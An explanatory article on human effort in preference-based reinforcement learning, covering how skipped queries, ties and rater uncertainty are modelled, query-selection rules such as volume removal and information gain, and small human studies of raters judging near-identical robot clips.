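# Human effort in learning from preferences: skipped queries, unsure raters and the cost per useful comparison

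## What a preference query asks and which answers a rater can give

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to behave as people want in tasks where nobody can write down what they want as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, called a policy, receives a number, the reward, after each action and is trained to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that produces those numbers, which is hard for some tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Almost anyone can recognise a well-scrambled egg, however, so the method asks a person, the rater, to watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such answers to score behaviour, and its scores serve as the reward.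 Each request to compare is called a query, and each clip is called a segment.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer. They saw no clear way to write a reward for backflips by hand. Developers of language models use the same scheme, but raters compare two written answers instead of two video clips.

### The training loop

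The method runs as a cycle:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and the system records what it does.
2. The system cuts segments from the recordings, pairs them and sends the pairs to a rater.
3. A fitting routine adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
4. The policy trains on those scores. Its behaviour changes, and the next pairs come from the new behaviour.

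Returning to the first step matters. When Christiano and colleagues drew all their queries from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on and on. Some later methods don't return to the first step. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws every pair from a fixed store of old recordings and trains the policy once, after the last query.

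The simplest way to choose the pairs is to draw them at random. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling: they trained three copies of the reward model, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the copies' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting answers from crowdworkers, offers both methods, along with a rule that favours the policy's recent behaviour.

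### From an answer to a reward

An answer is a choice, and a reward is a number, so the method needs a rule that connects them. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards that the reward model gives the two segments, each summed over the length of the clip. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment is

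$$\hat P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The probability that the rater prefers the first option depends only on its lead, $R_1-R_2$. A lead of zero gives a probability of one half, and each extra point of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Similarly, in chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The system stores the rater's answer as a pair of weights, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that add up to one. Training then makes the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

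$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \log \hat P + \mu_2 \log (1-\hat P)\right]$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first segment a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, so the first has a lead of 1 and $\hat P$ is 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead is $\hat P - \mu_1$, so one training step moves the lead by $\mu_1 - \hat P$ times the step size. The table shows the result of a step of size one, as if training could adjust the lead directly. Real training changes the weights of a neural network, which in turn changes the lead.

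| Rater's answer | Weights | Loss | Lead after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Second is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Cannot tell | none | none | 1.00 |

A clear answer for the first segment keeps widening its lead over the second in the reward model's scores for as long as training continues. An answer of "equal" pulls the lead towards zero, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. If the model already scores the two segments alike, "equal" changes nothing, while a clear answer would move the lead by half a point.

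The half-and-half label is somewhat makeshift. The Bradley-Terry model has no "equal" outcome, so the label counts a tie as half a vote for each side; other choice models give ties their own probability. Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is far better, and the plain formula gives such slips almost no chance.

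### Four possible answers

The raters Christiano and colleagues hired answered with the arrow keys. Left and right chose a clip, up meant "tie" and down meant "can't tell". Their instructions were to answer "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. For one task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the instructions were to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells", where it had slid off the edge of the screen. The system trained on ties with a label split equally between the two clips and left "can't tells" out of its database.

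Other studies offer a different set of buttons, and the choice decides where a rater's doubt ends up:

- Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had a "same" button and a "can't tell" button. They excluded the "can't tell" answers, while remarking that someone might extract information from them.
- Yuan and colleagues' format has codes for first, second and equal, and none for "cannot tell". A confused rater has to guess or call a tie, and the data do not show which ties began as confusion.
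- Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, store only first or second, a forced choice. Doubt then turns into wrong labels.
- *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lets the rater enter any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.87, to express a weak preference.
- In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) the rater is a language model. It answers 0 when it is not confident, and the system drops those pairs.

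An answer can be useful even if the reward model isn't trained on it. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching four-legged robots to walk, excludes undecided answers from the reward model's training and uses them to train a separate network that predicts whether a person will be able to judge a pair. *CLARIFY* uses skipped queries in a similar way, to learn which clips people find hard to tell apart.

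### Three meanings of a skip

Researchers call it a skip when a rater declines to answer a query and the system discards it. They disagree about when a rater would decline.

*B-Pref* (2021) is a widely used benchmark in which programs stand in for human raters. The simulated rater skips a query when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and the benchmark assumes this when their rewards fall below a threshold. When two good clips are similar in quality, the rater answers "equal".

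*CLARIFY* uses "skip" for clips that are too close to compare, whether good or bad. Mu and colleagues note that this differs from *B-Pref*, and that LiRE, an earlier method they compare against, gives such pairs the half-and-half label. So when a rater can't choose between two clips, *CLARIFY* discards the query, while LiRE trains on it.

The remaining meaning is that the rater cannot judge, as with the pendulum that slid off the screen. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, describe a subtler case, in which the clips come from different stages of a task. In one clip a robot arm moves towards a window handle, and in the other it is already pulling the handle. The clips are easy to tell apart, but good reaching and good pulling have no common scale. Even when raters answer such a query, the answer may be of little use. Luan and colleagues found that people tended to prefer whichever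 clip came later in the task, which reveals more about the stage than about how well the robot performed it.

Under these definitions, raters can answer the same query differently. Suppose a robot that is learning to walk falls over in both clips, but much sooner in one. *B-Pref*'s rater skips the query because neither clip shows walking, while *CLARIFY*'s rater picks the clip with the later fall. If both clips instead show a good stride and differ only slightly, *B-Pref*'s rater calls it a tie and *CLARIFY*'s rater skips.

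The meaning of "skip" can also vary within one paper. *B-Pref* defines a skip by low reward, but its results section describes the same rater as skipping queries with similar behaviours. Recent papers have not settled on one rule. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) first checks whether both segments are poor and, if so, discards the query. Otherwise, it records a tie if the segments are close, so two equally poor segments never count as a tie. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes *B-Pref*'s rule correctly, but its own experiments, in which raters label one segment at a time, simulate skips by deleting labels at random.

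Skip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule for skipping. The rules also differ in what information is lost when a query is discarded. If the rater skips because both clips are bad, the system loses the information that both deserve a low reward. If the rater skips because the clips are too close, it loses the information that their rewards are similar, which a tie label would have kept. If the rater cannot judge the clips, discarding the query loses almost nothing except the time spent on it.

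### Looking alike and being worth the same

A rater may find two clips "too close to compare" because they look the same, or because they look different but are equally far from what the rater wants. Kadokawa and colleagues build their method on the second case. In their test with people, the ideal robot carried its body at a height of 45 centimetres. A robot walking at 37 centimetres is easy to tell from one at 53, since one crouches and the other stands tall, but each misses the target by 8 centimetres. A rater who hesitates here can see the difference but has no reason to prefer either clip.

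Conversely, a pair can look the same but differ in something the rater would care about. The standard reward for several simulated robots includes a penalty for using a lot of force in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because viewers cannot see the force. In *FARPLS*, a study by Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) of how people compare videos of a robot arm, participants said they would take power use and contact force into account if they had that information, which the videos did not show.

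"Equal" correctly describes the crouching robot and the tall one, so the half-and-half label rightly trains the reward model to score them the same. But if two clips differ in a way the rater can't see, the same label trains the model to ignore that difference. An instruction to press "tie" when the clips look about the same does not distinguish these two cases. Neither does Kadokawa and colleagues' "can't decide" button, which covers both pairs of equal merit and pairs that are hard to rank.

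People can find it easy to choose between two clips with equal total reward. Knox and colleagues describe a game in which the player loses one point per step. Two clips of two steps each total minus two, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. But every move in one clip leads towards the goal and every move in the other is a mistake, so most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose replacing summed reward with regret, a measure of how far the moves fall short of the best ones available. They tested both rules on 1,812 answers from 50 people. Always predicting equal odds gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. *SP3O* (2026) observes that most of the literature still assumes summed reward. Many studies also use the return difference, the gap in total reward between two clips, as a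 proxy for how hard a query is for people, which wrongly classes pairs like the one in the game as hard.

### Queries and minutes

Researchers usually compare methods at a fixed budget of queries, as *B-Pref* does. With simulated raters there is little else to count, because a program answers at once, but the time people take per query varies. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per query, with clips of 1 to 2 seconds. Kadokawa and colleagues measured about 7 seconds. The 12 participants in Lyu and colleagues' first study watched videos of a whole pick-and-place task and took 15.4 minutes on average for 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair.

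A query budget counts all of these equally. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that, with the number of queries fixed, the amount of behaviour each query covers matters much more than which segments the system picks. Christiano and colleagues found that, after a short start-up time in which raters work out what they are looking at, the time per query grows roughly in proportion to clip length. Some of the gain from longer clips is therefore offset by extra rater time, which the budget leaves out.

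In *CLARIFY*, a skipped query still uses one unit of the budget, even though the reward model never trains on it. Kadokawa and colleagues' raters pressed "can't decide" about 60% of the time on the pairs closest in merit. If those pairs took the average 7 seconds each, raters spent about 17 seconds for each preference they stated.

Disagreement sampling looks for informative queries by choosing pairs that copies of the reward model disagree about, but this can favor the pairs that are hardest for raters to judge. Mu and colleagues show in *S-EPOA* that if every copy errs by a similar amount on every segment, the copies disagree most about pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal.

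## What a near-tie is worth in theory

An answer is useful to a learning system if it changes which reward functions look plausible. When two clips are nearly tied, the rater could easily have given either answer, so the one they give changes little. A rule for choosing queries can still rank near-ties highly if it counts only the learner's uncertainty. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split that range in half, the robot would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the owner cannot see the difference between the two speeds.

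### Volume removal and information gain

The learner in this work keeps a large set of candidate reward functions, each weighted by how plausible it is. After each answer, the learner multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. Volume removal, a popular rule for choosing queries, picks the query that is expected to remove the most total weight.

Let $P(q)$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the candidates. That answer arrives with probability $P(q)$ and leaves a share $P(q)$ of the weight standing, so the expected share removed is

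$$1-\sum_q P(q)^2$$

With two possible answers, this reaches its maximum of one half when the learner's forecast is 50/50. Two identical clips meet that condition, because every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Each candidate therefore loses half its weight whichever clip the rater picks. The learner then rescales the weights to add up to one, which returns them to their previous values.

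Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with identical options always maximises volume removal. (One line of the printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, which would contradict the paper's own example. Squaring the averages, as above, gives the stated result.) Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that search routines rarely find the true maximum and settle on some other query, which may be more informative.

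They propose to choose queries by information gain instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over candidates of } H(\text{answer}\mid\text{candidate})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the rater's uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew the rater's reward function exactly.

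Suppose there are only two candidates for what the owner wants, speed or caution, and both are equally plausible. The table compares four queries. The first two columns give the chance that the rater picks the first clip under each candidate.

| If speed | If caution | Volume removed | Learner's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
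| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score. Information gain is zero for the identical clips and 0.71 bits for the query on which either kind of owner would have a firm opinion. In the last row, the query is easy because the rater has a clear preference, but both candidates predict that preference equally well, so the answer gives the learner no information.

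The value of an answer falls quickly as a query approaches a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the two candidates predict small reward gaps of equal size $g$ and opposite sign, an answer provides about $0.18\,g^2$ bits, so halving the gap cuts its value to a quarter. The 60/40 query corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, and roughly 25 answers to it provide as much information as one answer to the 95/5 query.

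Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in simulations of four robot and driving tasks, and people in a user study found its queries easier to answer. But the second term of the formula comes from a model of how people choose, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits the method.

### Ties as a third answer

Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with an "About Equal" option by assuming a threshold, $\delta$. The rater perceives the reward gap $g$ with some random error, and states a preference only if the perceived gap is larger than $\delta$ in one direction or the other. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probabilities are

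$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-g}},\qquad P(\text{second})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+g}}$$

and a tie takes the rest. With $\delta=0$, ties vanish and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Statisticians were already modelling near-ties in the 1960s by adding a threshold, a difference below which a rater has no preference. Glenn and David added one to a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper added one to Bradley-Terry itself in 1967 (*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, 2026). Both pairs illustrated their models with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon and had no preference in 43 of the 300 comparisons (Agresti, *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, 1992). Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, used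 a threshold to predict how commuters in New Jersey would travel to their railway station. On commuters held back for testing, the model with a threshold predicted significantly better than the model without one.

Krishnan called the threshold a minimum perceivable difference, and *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) likewise describes it as a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. But the formula applies the threshold to the gap in reward, not to how different the items look, so the crouching robot and the tall one from the previous section count as a close pair.

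In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1. Two equally good clips then produce a tie 46% of the time, while a pair with a reward gap of 2 produces one 22% of the time, so a tie is evidence that the gap is small. If a learner starts with even odds on "no gap" and "a gap of 2", a single tie raises the probability of "no gap" to 68%. A forced choice would leave the odds unchanged if the learner had no idea which clip would be better if there were a gap, because either answer would be equally likely under both hypotheses.

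A tie option also makes the other answers more reliable. Suppose the learner knows that the gap is 2 but not which clip is better. A rater with a threshold of 1 who may answer "equal" provides 0.52 bits on average. If the same rater has to choose, and flips a coin whenever the clips seem equal, the average drops to 0.37 bits, because the learner can't tell the coin flips from the real preferences.

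The "About Equal" option also partly repairs volume removal. With three possible answers, identical clips remove 0.64 of the weight, less than the maximum of 0.67, so volume removal no longer ranks them first. When Bıyık and colleagues had the learner ignore "About Equal" answers, it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, with very little difference in the fourth.

All of this depends on knowing the threshold, which may vary. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* allows it to differ between people and with the conditions of the choice. In one test, Bıyık and colleagues gave each simulated rater a different threshold between 0 and 2 and had the learner estimate it along with the reward. The tie option still helped, though less than when the learner knew the threshold.

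### What discarding ties does to the reward

Many systems drop ties and fit a plain Bradley-Terry model to the remaining answers. Under the threshold model, this overestimates the gaps. At a true gap of 2 with $\delta=1$, the rater picks the better clip 73% of the time, the worse clip 5% of the time and neither 22% of the time. The better clip therefore wins 94% of the stated preferences, which Bradley-Terry fits with a gap of 2.7.

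In general, the fit infers the logarithm of the ratio between the two stated preferences:

$$g_{\text{inferred}}=\ln\frac{1+e^{\delta+g}}{1+e^{\delta-g}}$$

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the matching result for raters who have no tie option and choose at random when two answers seem equal. Here the error goes the other way, and gaps look too small. Their result also covers the half-and-half label, since a label of half a vote each has the same average effect on the loss as a fair coin flip. For $\delta=1$ the two formulas give:

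| True gap | Ties | Better clip's share of stated preferences | Gap inferred, ties discarded | Gap inferred, ties as half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 81% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22% | 94% | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4% | 99% | 4.96 | 3.58 |

Discarding ties can add at most $\delta$ (here 1) to a gap, while the half-and-half label can subtract at most 0.43. So although the label is makeshift, its worst-case error in this model is smaller than that of discarding ties.

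Neither treatment changes which clip comes out ahead, but the sizes of the gaps matter because training trades one gap off against another. If discarding ties multiplied every gap by the same number, only the reward's units would change, but the table shows that it stretches small gaps proportionally more than large ones. It also makes the gaps inconsistent. If one clip beats a second by 1 and the second beats a third by 1, the two inferred gaps sum to 2.87, while comparing the first with the third directly gives 2.74. A reward model assigns each clip a single score, so it cannot fit both totals.

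The conclusion depends on the choice of tie model. Davidson proposed another in 1970, in which the weight of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' merits. In that model, the ratio of first-clip answers to second-clip answers is exactly what Bradley-Terry predicts, so discarding ties loses some data but introduces no bias. Ties also become rarer more slowly as the gap grows. If both models predict ties on 46% of pairs at equality, Davidson's predicts them on 36% of pairs with a gap of 2 and 19% of pairs with a gap of 4, compared with 22% and 4% for the threshold model. Anyone with enough repeated comparisons could check which pattern their raters follow before deciding what to do with ties.

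Real votes support the assumption that ties are more common among close pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Voters declared ties more often when the two models were more evenly matched, with a correlation of −0.58 between tie rate and winning margin. Among the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21%. The paper concludes that discarding ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are.

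Evidence that correcting the bias improves training is weaker. Liu and colleagues applied their correction to a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, collected without a tie option. With a threshold of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, a small language model's accuracy at predicting the preferences rose from 53% to 60%. Two language models then compared a larger model trained this way with its uncorrected version, and the corrected model won 56% of decided comparisons with one judge and 54% with the other. But that threshold implies that raters would call two thirds of equally good pairs a tie. When the same two judges labelled ties in the dataset, they found them in about 0.5% and 2% of pairs. The correction adds a margin to the training loss, and the margin may help for reasons unrelated to ties. Liu and colleagues had no human-labelled ties to test this on.

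### Skips that show where the balance lies

Skips can also show a learner where the rater's preference changes. For example, a rater might compare one reference clip of a walking robot with a series of clips in which the robot walks faster and faster. At some speed the rater's preference flips. If the rater skips more often near that speed, a rise in skips shows that the flip is close.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse this situation in general terms. A hidden boundary divides a line into two classes, and a labeler can name a point's class, rightly or wrongly, or abstain. Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along it. It cuts off the quarter of the interval beyond an outer point once it is statistically clear either that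 most labels at that point put the boundary on the other side, or that the labeler abstains less often there than at the middle point.

Suppose two labelers fail to give a useful answer on the same fraction of queries, and that fraction rises to 100% at the decision boundary. The first labeler abstains on those queries and never makes an error, while the second never abstains and answers them at random. The learner needs about $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ queries to the first labeler to locate the boundary to within $\epsilon$, and about $\epsilon^{-2\gamma}$ to the second, where $\gamma$ describes how answers deteriorate near the boundary. With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is on the order of 100 queries versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

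The case of $\gamma=1$ shows why. At a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, the first labeler gives a truthful answer about once in 100 queries, and one such answer is enough. The second labeler is right 50.5% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 answers to distinguish that from a coin flip. Yan and colleagues note that a noisy label might mislead the algorithm, but an abstention never does.

The fast result needs strict conditions that preference raters may not meet. The abstention rate has to keep rising towards the boundary and reach 100% there. If a labeler abstains on 68% of queries throughout a wide region, the abstentions there don't help locate the boundary. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated rater ties on only 46% of perfectly equal pairs, and that share barely changes for small gaps. For a rater like that, the theory gives the slower rate, and a learner that ignored ties would find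 the boundary about as efficiently. Kadokawa and colleagues' raters, at about 60% on the closest pairs, are also well below 100%.

Skips must also indicate that the two clips are nearly tied. A rater who follows *B-Pref*'s rule skips when both clips are bad, however different they are, so a learner that treated those skips as near-ties would search for the boundary in the wrong place.

Other experiments with abstaining labelers had more modest results. In *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019), the labeler declined to label the examples nearest the boundary, as a crowdworker paid per label might. Methods designed for abstentions beat the alternatives only when the labeler declined 20 to 40% of examples.

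### Why disagreement sampling can favour close pairs

As the previous section noted, disagreement sampling can favour pairs with similar returns. Mu and colleagues' proof relies on one approximation and has three steps:

1. Each copy of the reward model estimates the total reward of each segment with a random error. The errors are independent and equally large for every segment.
2. A copy's estimate of the gap between two segments is therefore the true gap plus an error, and the typical size of that error is the same for all pairs.
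3. The copy converts its estimated gap into a probability with the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve. The curve is steepest at a gap of zero, with a slope of 0.25, and flattens to 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The same spread in estimated gaps thus produces the widest spread in probabilities when the true gap is zero.

For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the copies' predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.26 for two equal segments and 0.18 for two segments with a gap of 2. Disagreement sampling would choose the equal pair, even though the rater is equally likely to prefer either segment.

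The assumption in the first step is doubtful for clips that look alike. A neural network gives similar inputs similar scores, so if one copy overrates a clip, it will probably overrate a near-identical clip by about the same amount. The two errors mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the clips are identical, the errors cancel completely, so every copy predicts exactly 50% and the disagreement is zero. If the errors on two equal clips have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the predictions falls from 0.26 to 0.08, and disagreement sampling selects the pair with a gap of 2 instead. The ranking changes once the correlation passes about 0.65.

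So the proposition mainly concerns clips that look different but are worth the same, such as the crouching robot and the tall one. It explains less convincingly why raters see clips they cannot tell apart. In Mu and colleagues' simulations, the rater could distinguish only 24 to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement sampling, compared with 29 to 48% of those chosen by their own method, which looks for clearer queries. Comparing disagreement sampling with randomly drawn pairs would have tested the proposition more directly.

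Information gain has the same problem. If the learner uses the same copies as its candidate reward functions, with independent errors, the equal pair has an apparent gain of 0.22 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for the pair with a gap of 2. Most copies wrongly predict that the rater will prefer one of the equal clips, but they disagree about which. The learner can use information gain to reject a tie only if the candidates already agree that it is one. A tie option is especially useful when they don't, because an answer of "equal" moves every copy's estimate towards the truth, while a forced choice moves them all in an arbitrary direction.

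Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, call a similar tendency in ordinary classification "noise-seeking". They let the learner abstain instead of the labeler. The classifier may decline to predict on examples where the true label is close to a coin flip, so it no longer has to query them. This reduces the number of labels by an exponential factor compared with methods that must always predict. Preference learning can also leave some near-ties unresolved, because a policy that confuses two behaviours of nearly equal reward loses at most the small gap between them.

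### When to stop asking

Even a well-chosen query takes up a person's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the information gain of each query and let the robot continue only while

$$\max_Q\,\left[\text{gain}(Q)-c(Q)\right]\ge 0$$

The cost can represent the time the answer takes, the number of similar queries the person has already seen, or how hard the query is to interpret. If raters take longer to answer near-ties, those queries have a higher cost as well as yielding less information.

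In the earlier example with two candidates, the first 95/5 query is worth 0.71 bits. If the rater's answer favours "speed", the probability of that candidate rises to 95%, and another query of the same kind is worth 0.17 bits. After a second answer for "speed", the next is worth 0.01 bits. If the second answer instead contradicts the first, the candidates are level again and the next query is worth 0.71 bits. If the robot asks only queries worth more than 0.05 bits, it stops after two matching answers and never asks the 60/40 query, which is worth at most 0.03 bits.

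Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal. Their proof relies on answers giving overlapping information, so asking a query later adds, on average, no more information than asking it now. If the best query isn't worth its cost now, no series of further queries is worth its total cost.

That covers lists fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its second query after hearing the first answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner has an unusual requirement, which is equally likely to be strict or mild. Asking whether the requirement exists yields 0.47 bits. Asking first whether there is a strict requirement yields 0.29 bits, since the answer is "no" 95% of the time. If the effort of answering each query is valued at 0.5 bits, neither query is worth asking on its own, so a robot following the rule stops. But the robot could ask whether the requirement exists and, only if the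 answer is "yes", ask whether it is strict. That second query would yield a full bit. The plan yields 0.57 bits on average for an average effort of 0.55 bits, a small net gain.

The 2019 paper claimed that choosing the best query one step at a time comes provably close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdrew that guarantee in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, because information gain lacks the mathematical property that the guarantee requires when each query depends on earlier answers. They kept the stopping rule.

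Setting the cost, which has to be in bits, is harder in practice. Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on 100 simulated users so that the queries ended roughly when three in a row had barely changed how well the learned reward matched the true one. On 100 new simulated users, the robot stopped close to the best point. Applying the rule to people requires deciding how many seconds of a rater's time one bit is worth.

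## Experiments with people when two behaviours look alike

In three small experiments, people declined to choose between two behaviours more often as the behaviours got closer in merit, and the choices they did make matched the researchers' answer key less often. In each experiment, the answer key was a formula the researchers had written or a target they had set. The one large study, with more than 2,000 raters, is harder to interpret, and its report contains two opposite conclusions about whether queries get harder as training goes on.

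### Hesitation and error on close pairs

Kadokawa and colleagues measured hesitation directly to get realistic thresholds for a simulated rater. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in 25 ways, combining five body heights (29 to 61 centimetres) with five body tilts (−8 to 8 degrees). Five participants each judged the same 105 pairs of clips in random order. A reference video showed the ideal robot, level and 45 centimetres high, and participants chose the clip that was closer to it or pressed "can't decide".

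Kadokawa and colleagues measure how close a pair is by its normalised difference, which is the gap between the two robots' errors. To calculate a robot's error, they add its deviation from the ideal height, as a fraction of a 40-centimetre range, to its deviation from the ideal tilt, as a fraction of a 20-degree range, and divide the sum by √2. A step of 8 centimetres or 4 degrees away from the ideal adds 0.14 to a robot's error. The crouching robot and the tall one from the first section both miss the ideal height by 8 centimetres, so their normalised difference is zero.

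On the closest pairs, participants pressed "can't decide" about 60% of the time. They pressed it less as the difference grew, and nobody pressed it when the difference was above 0.4. A difference above 0.4 is large, such as that between the ideal robot and one that is both 16 centimetres too low and tilted by 4 degrees. When participants chose, they picked the robot with the smaller error more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and every time when the difference was above 0.3. Each participant took about 7 seconds per answer and roughly 12 minutes for the whole set.

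So out of 100 queries on the closest pairs, about 60 end without a choice, at least 32 with the right choice and at most 8 with the wrong one. If there had been no "can't decide" button and participants had flipped a coin in those 60 cases, about 62 answers would have been right and 38 wrong. The button therefore keeps about 30 lucky guesses and 30 wrong labels out of the training data.

These numbers probably overstate how well raters do in practice. Someone training a robot to walk in a new way usually has no video of the ideal to compare against. Participants also had only two things to look at and were told to ignore the robot's gait. The 60% comes from five people and could easily be 45% or 75% in another group.

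Some of the errors may also be differences in priorities. Participants were free to decide whether height or tilt mattered more, as long as they considered both, but the formula behind the answer key gives them fixed weights. For example, the formula ranks a robot that has the right height but tilts by 4 degrees above one that is level but 16 centimetres too low. A participant who cares mostly about tilt would choose the level robot and be marked wrong, despite having seen both clips clearly.

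Mu and colleagues ran a related test for *S-EPOA*, in which the rater had to choose. The authors were the raters. They watched 1.5-second clips of simulated robots running and walking, and answered 60 queries at each of several return differences. As the return difference shrank, their answers matched the task's reward less often. Sixty answers per return difference are enough to show this trend, but not to locate the difference at which people start to fail. If raters are right 70% of the time, a sample of that size will typically give a figure between 58% and 82%.

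For *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a skip option, again with the authors as raters and 1.5-second clips. They answered 20 queries per return difference, in an experiment with three random seeds. The return differences were 300, 100 and 10 for turning a dial and hammering a nail, and 30, 10 and 1 for walking. The walking task gives at most 1 point per step and a clip lasts 50 steps, so the walking differences are 60%, 20% and 2% of the highest possible return.

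Both the clarity ratio and the accuracy rose with the return difference. If people had skipped exactly the queries on which they would otherwise have guessed, accuracy on the remaining queries would have stayed high at every level, so the raters felt sure enough to give some of their wrong answers. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants likewise made errors only on the closer pairs, although they could have pressed "can't decide".

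Using the authors as raters saves money, but they know the tasks and what result to expect. Their written instructions also follow the reward very closely. For the dial task, the rater first checks how accurately the arm reaches the dial, then how well the gripper has closed, then how near the arm is to its target. The instructions name the matching reward component after each step. A match rate from this set-up mostly shows how well an expert can apply a known formula by eye.

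The instructions and the formula can still disagree. For walking, the rater should first choose the robot that stands more stably, and compare speed only if both are equally stable. The reward instead multiplies a score for posture by a score for speed. Suppose one clip shows the robot standing perfectly still and upright, and the other shows it walking at the target speed with its body 15 centimetres too low. A rater who follows the instructions exactly picks the first clip, but the standard reward for this task gives that clip about 8 points and the second about 45. The rater's choice would therefore be wrong by the reward, even though the return difference of about 37 is larger than any that Mu and colleagues tested for walking.

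### Seeing a difference and finding it easy to choose

A rater may see clearly that two clips differ and still struggle to say which is better. After every query, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice had been easy. Participants also answered yes or no to "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?"

Fifteen people took part in the simulated tasks, driving a car near another car and tossing an object into a basket. Twelve others worked with a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which reached for a goal among obstacles. Each participant first ranked a list of features described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers later. They then answered 30 queries, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues mixed the two kinds in random order so that participants did not know which rule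 had produced a query.

In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain queries as easier than the volume-removal queries (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people said they could not tell apart, which information gain avoided. Bıyık and colleagues report that this difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not for the Fetch robot. So the flaw described in the previous section, that volume removal gives identical clips its top score, also affects real users.

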